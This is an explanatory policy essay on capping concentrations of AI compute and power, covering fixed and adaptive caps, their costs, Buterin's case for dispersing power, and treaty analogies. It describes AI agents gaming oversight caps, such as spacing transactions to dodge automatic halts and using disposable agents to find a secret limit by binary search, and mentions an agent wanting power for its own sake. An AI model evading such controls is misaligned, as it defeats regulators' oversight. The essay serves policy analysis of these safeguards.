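Owners and users of chips have different kinds of power. Anthropic decides what to run on the chips it rents from Google, but Google could end its access. A regulator worried about runaway agents would want to cap how many chips each user can run, while one worried about a company that could shut down its rivals would cap how many each owner can hold. The country figure is based on where companies have their headquarters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't break down chips by location, and US companies often build data centers abroad, where another government could seize or regulate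 them.

The shares are also changing quickly. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. If it kept quadrupling every year while the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year, OpenAI would have more than a third of that total in early 2029. Growth that fast may not last, but Epoch AI also expects, in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, that the leading developers may have a much larger share within a few years.

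### Fixed and adaptive caps

A fixed, public cap is easy to plan for, and outsiders can check whether the authorities apply it fairly, but agents can also game it. Tomašev and colleagues warn, for example, that agents could space out their transactions to avoid setting off an automatic halt. Their remedy is to use hidden, changing triggers, which they compare to a financial audit in which the company does not know what the auditor will examine.

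Staying just below a limit is harmless if the limit marks the real boundary of danger. A ledger that tolerates 33 faulty computers is safe with exactly 33. The problem arises when a regulator measures a stand-in for danger, such as bursts of transactions, because an agent can change the measurement without changing what it is doing. US banks, for example, must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so criminals began making several smaller ones. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. Banks also report suspicious patterns below the limit, and are not allowed to tell the customer.

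An attacker may be able to discover a secret limit by testing it. Suppose the limit could be at any of 1,000 levels, and the attacker can see when an agent triggers it. The attacker can find the limit with ten disposable agents by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. Giving each agent its own random limit would prevent this. If each limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 10 percent, an agent at 6 percent has a 20 percent chance of being over its own limit, whatever the attacker has learned from other agents.

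An adaptive cap tightens when warning signs appear. The DeepMind proposal has several levels of response, from raising transaction costs or slowing particular agents to pausing all nonessential activity. A regulator can then leave ordinary agents alone most of the time, but some warnings will be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 agents are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. The regulator would restrict about 100 harmless agents to stop nine dangerous ones.

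Warnings can also come too late. Suppose a regulator is alerted when a holder reaches 8 percent of a market, and the danger begins at 10 percent. If the holder's share grows by a tenth each month, the regulator has about ten weeks to act. That may be enough time to investigate a company, but agents can move money in seconds, so they could pass 10 percent before the regulator responds.

### What caps cost

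Limiting each agent's resources would make some work slower or more expensive. Hyland and colleagues accept "reduced general capability per unit of compute" as a consequence of building systems from many limited agents. They consider the tradeoff well worth making but do not estimate the size of the loss. The studies they cite suggest that it depends on the task. Several agents work well on jobs that divide into parallel parts, such as checking 1,000 contracts, while one agent may do better when every step depends on the last or when it has to keep all the information in view. A tight limit on each agent would therefore most hinder long, connected reasoning, including much scientific work.

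Those who ignore a cap gain an advantage over those who obey it. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related problem with safety checks, which make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may choose a careless competitor. They suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more. This could work for agents that need customers, but not for one that wanted power for its own sake.

The effect could be large between countries. If the five big US companies stopped adding chips while everyone else's computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, their share would fall from 71 percent to about 48 percent after one year and 27 percent after two. The US government is unlikely to accept this unless its rivals face similar limits that it can verify.

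Enforcing a cap would also concentrate power, as would keeping a registry of owners. An authority that can switch off other people's computers may need few of its own, so its share of resources would not reflect its power. Secret limits would increase this power, because outsiders could not tell whether the authority had treated friends and enemies alike. As a partial remedy, the authority could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each secret limit in advance and reveal the limit later. Outsiders could then check that it had not changed the limit to suit the case.

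### The case for a balance of power

Vitalik Buterin made a general argument for dispersing power in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, he says people value the progress that governments, companies and civil society bring, but fear any of them that becomes too strong. In a translation published by the news site ChainCatcher, he argues that companies pursue profit efficiently, and that as they grow larger and more capable, this goal departs further from what their users and society want. The same worry applies to an AI agent whose goal is only roughly right.

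Buterin thinks large organisations have natural advantages that compound. If a firm with twice its rival's resources makes slightly more than twice the progress, its lead grows every year. In the past, large organisations were clumsy, and their ideas and workers moved to competitors. Automation now lets a few people run an enormous operation, and companies can sell software that customers can use but not inspect or change.

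Buterin's remedy is to make technology spread faster. Governments could require common technical standards and ban contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. Programmers could use copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified program to share its code. Competitors could build products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission, a practice he calls adversarial interoperability.

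These measures are easier to apply than caps because nobody has to identify controllers or measure their shares. They also sacrifice less capability, since they help others catch up instead of holding the leader back. But they spread dangerous capabilities. Open-weight models six months behind the leaders would make it harder for one company to dominate, but they would also make it easier for a small group to carry out an attack. Buterin has long argued for developing defensive technologies, such as more secure software and better detection of new diseases, ahead of offensive ones. His case for dispersing power is much stronger if the defensive technologies do come first.

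Aarne and Petrie consider how governments could guarantee one another that none will get far ahead in AI. Besides limits on computing, they discuss capping models' measured abilities, sharing access to the best models, and giving each bloc a veto over the others' AI development. In the simplest form of the veto, a bloc could disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding licences for the chips. They do not expect governments to use the veto often. Its purpose is to give countries that have fallen behind enough leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. It also avoids the need for a single powerful enforcer, though any bloc could abuse it.

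Governments have tried to cap shares of military power before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, so no signatory could have more than 31 percent of the total. The treaty stopped an expensive race to build battleships, though the navies went on to compete in cruisers. Japan's 18 percent understated its strength in the western Pacific, because the Americans and the British had to spread their ships over several oceans. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

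Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Aarne and Petrie are unsure whether military AI would be as visible. If a country had to build huge numbers of drones to benefit from better AI, its rivals could count them. But the advantage might come from cyberattacks, better strategy or persuasion, which require no new weapons.

Countries could instead promise not to develop anything that would undermine another's nuclear deterrent. This would not require equal shares of anything. France has only about 2 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, but an attacker would still have to fear retaliation. But the promise would be extremely difficult to verify, because a new technology might threaten the deterrent in a way nobody had foreseen. By the time that technology appeared, the countries that had relied on the promise could be too far behind to respond.
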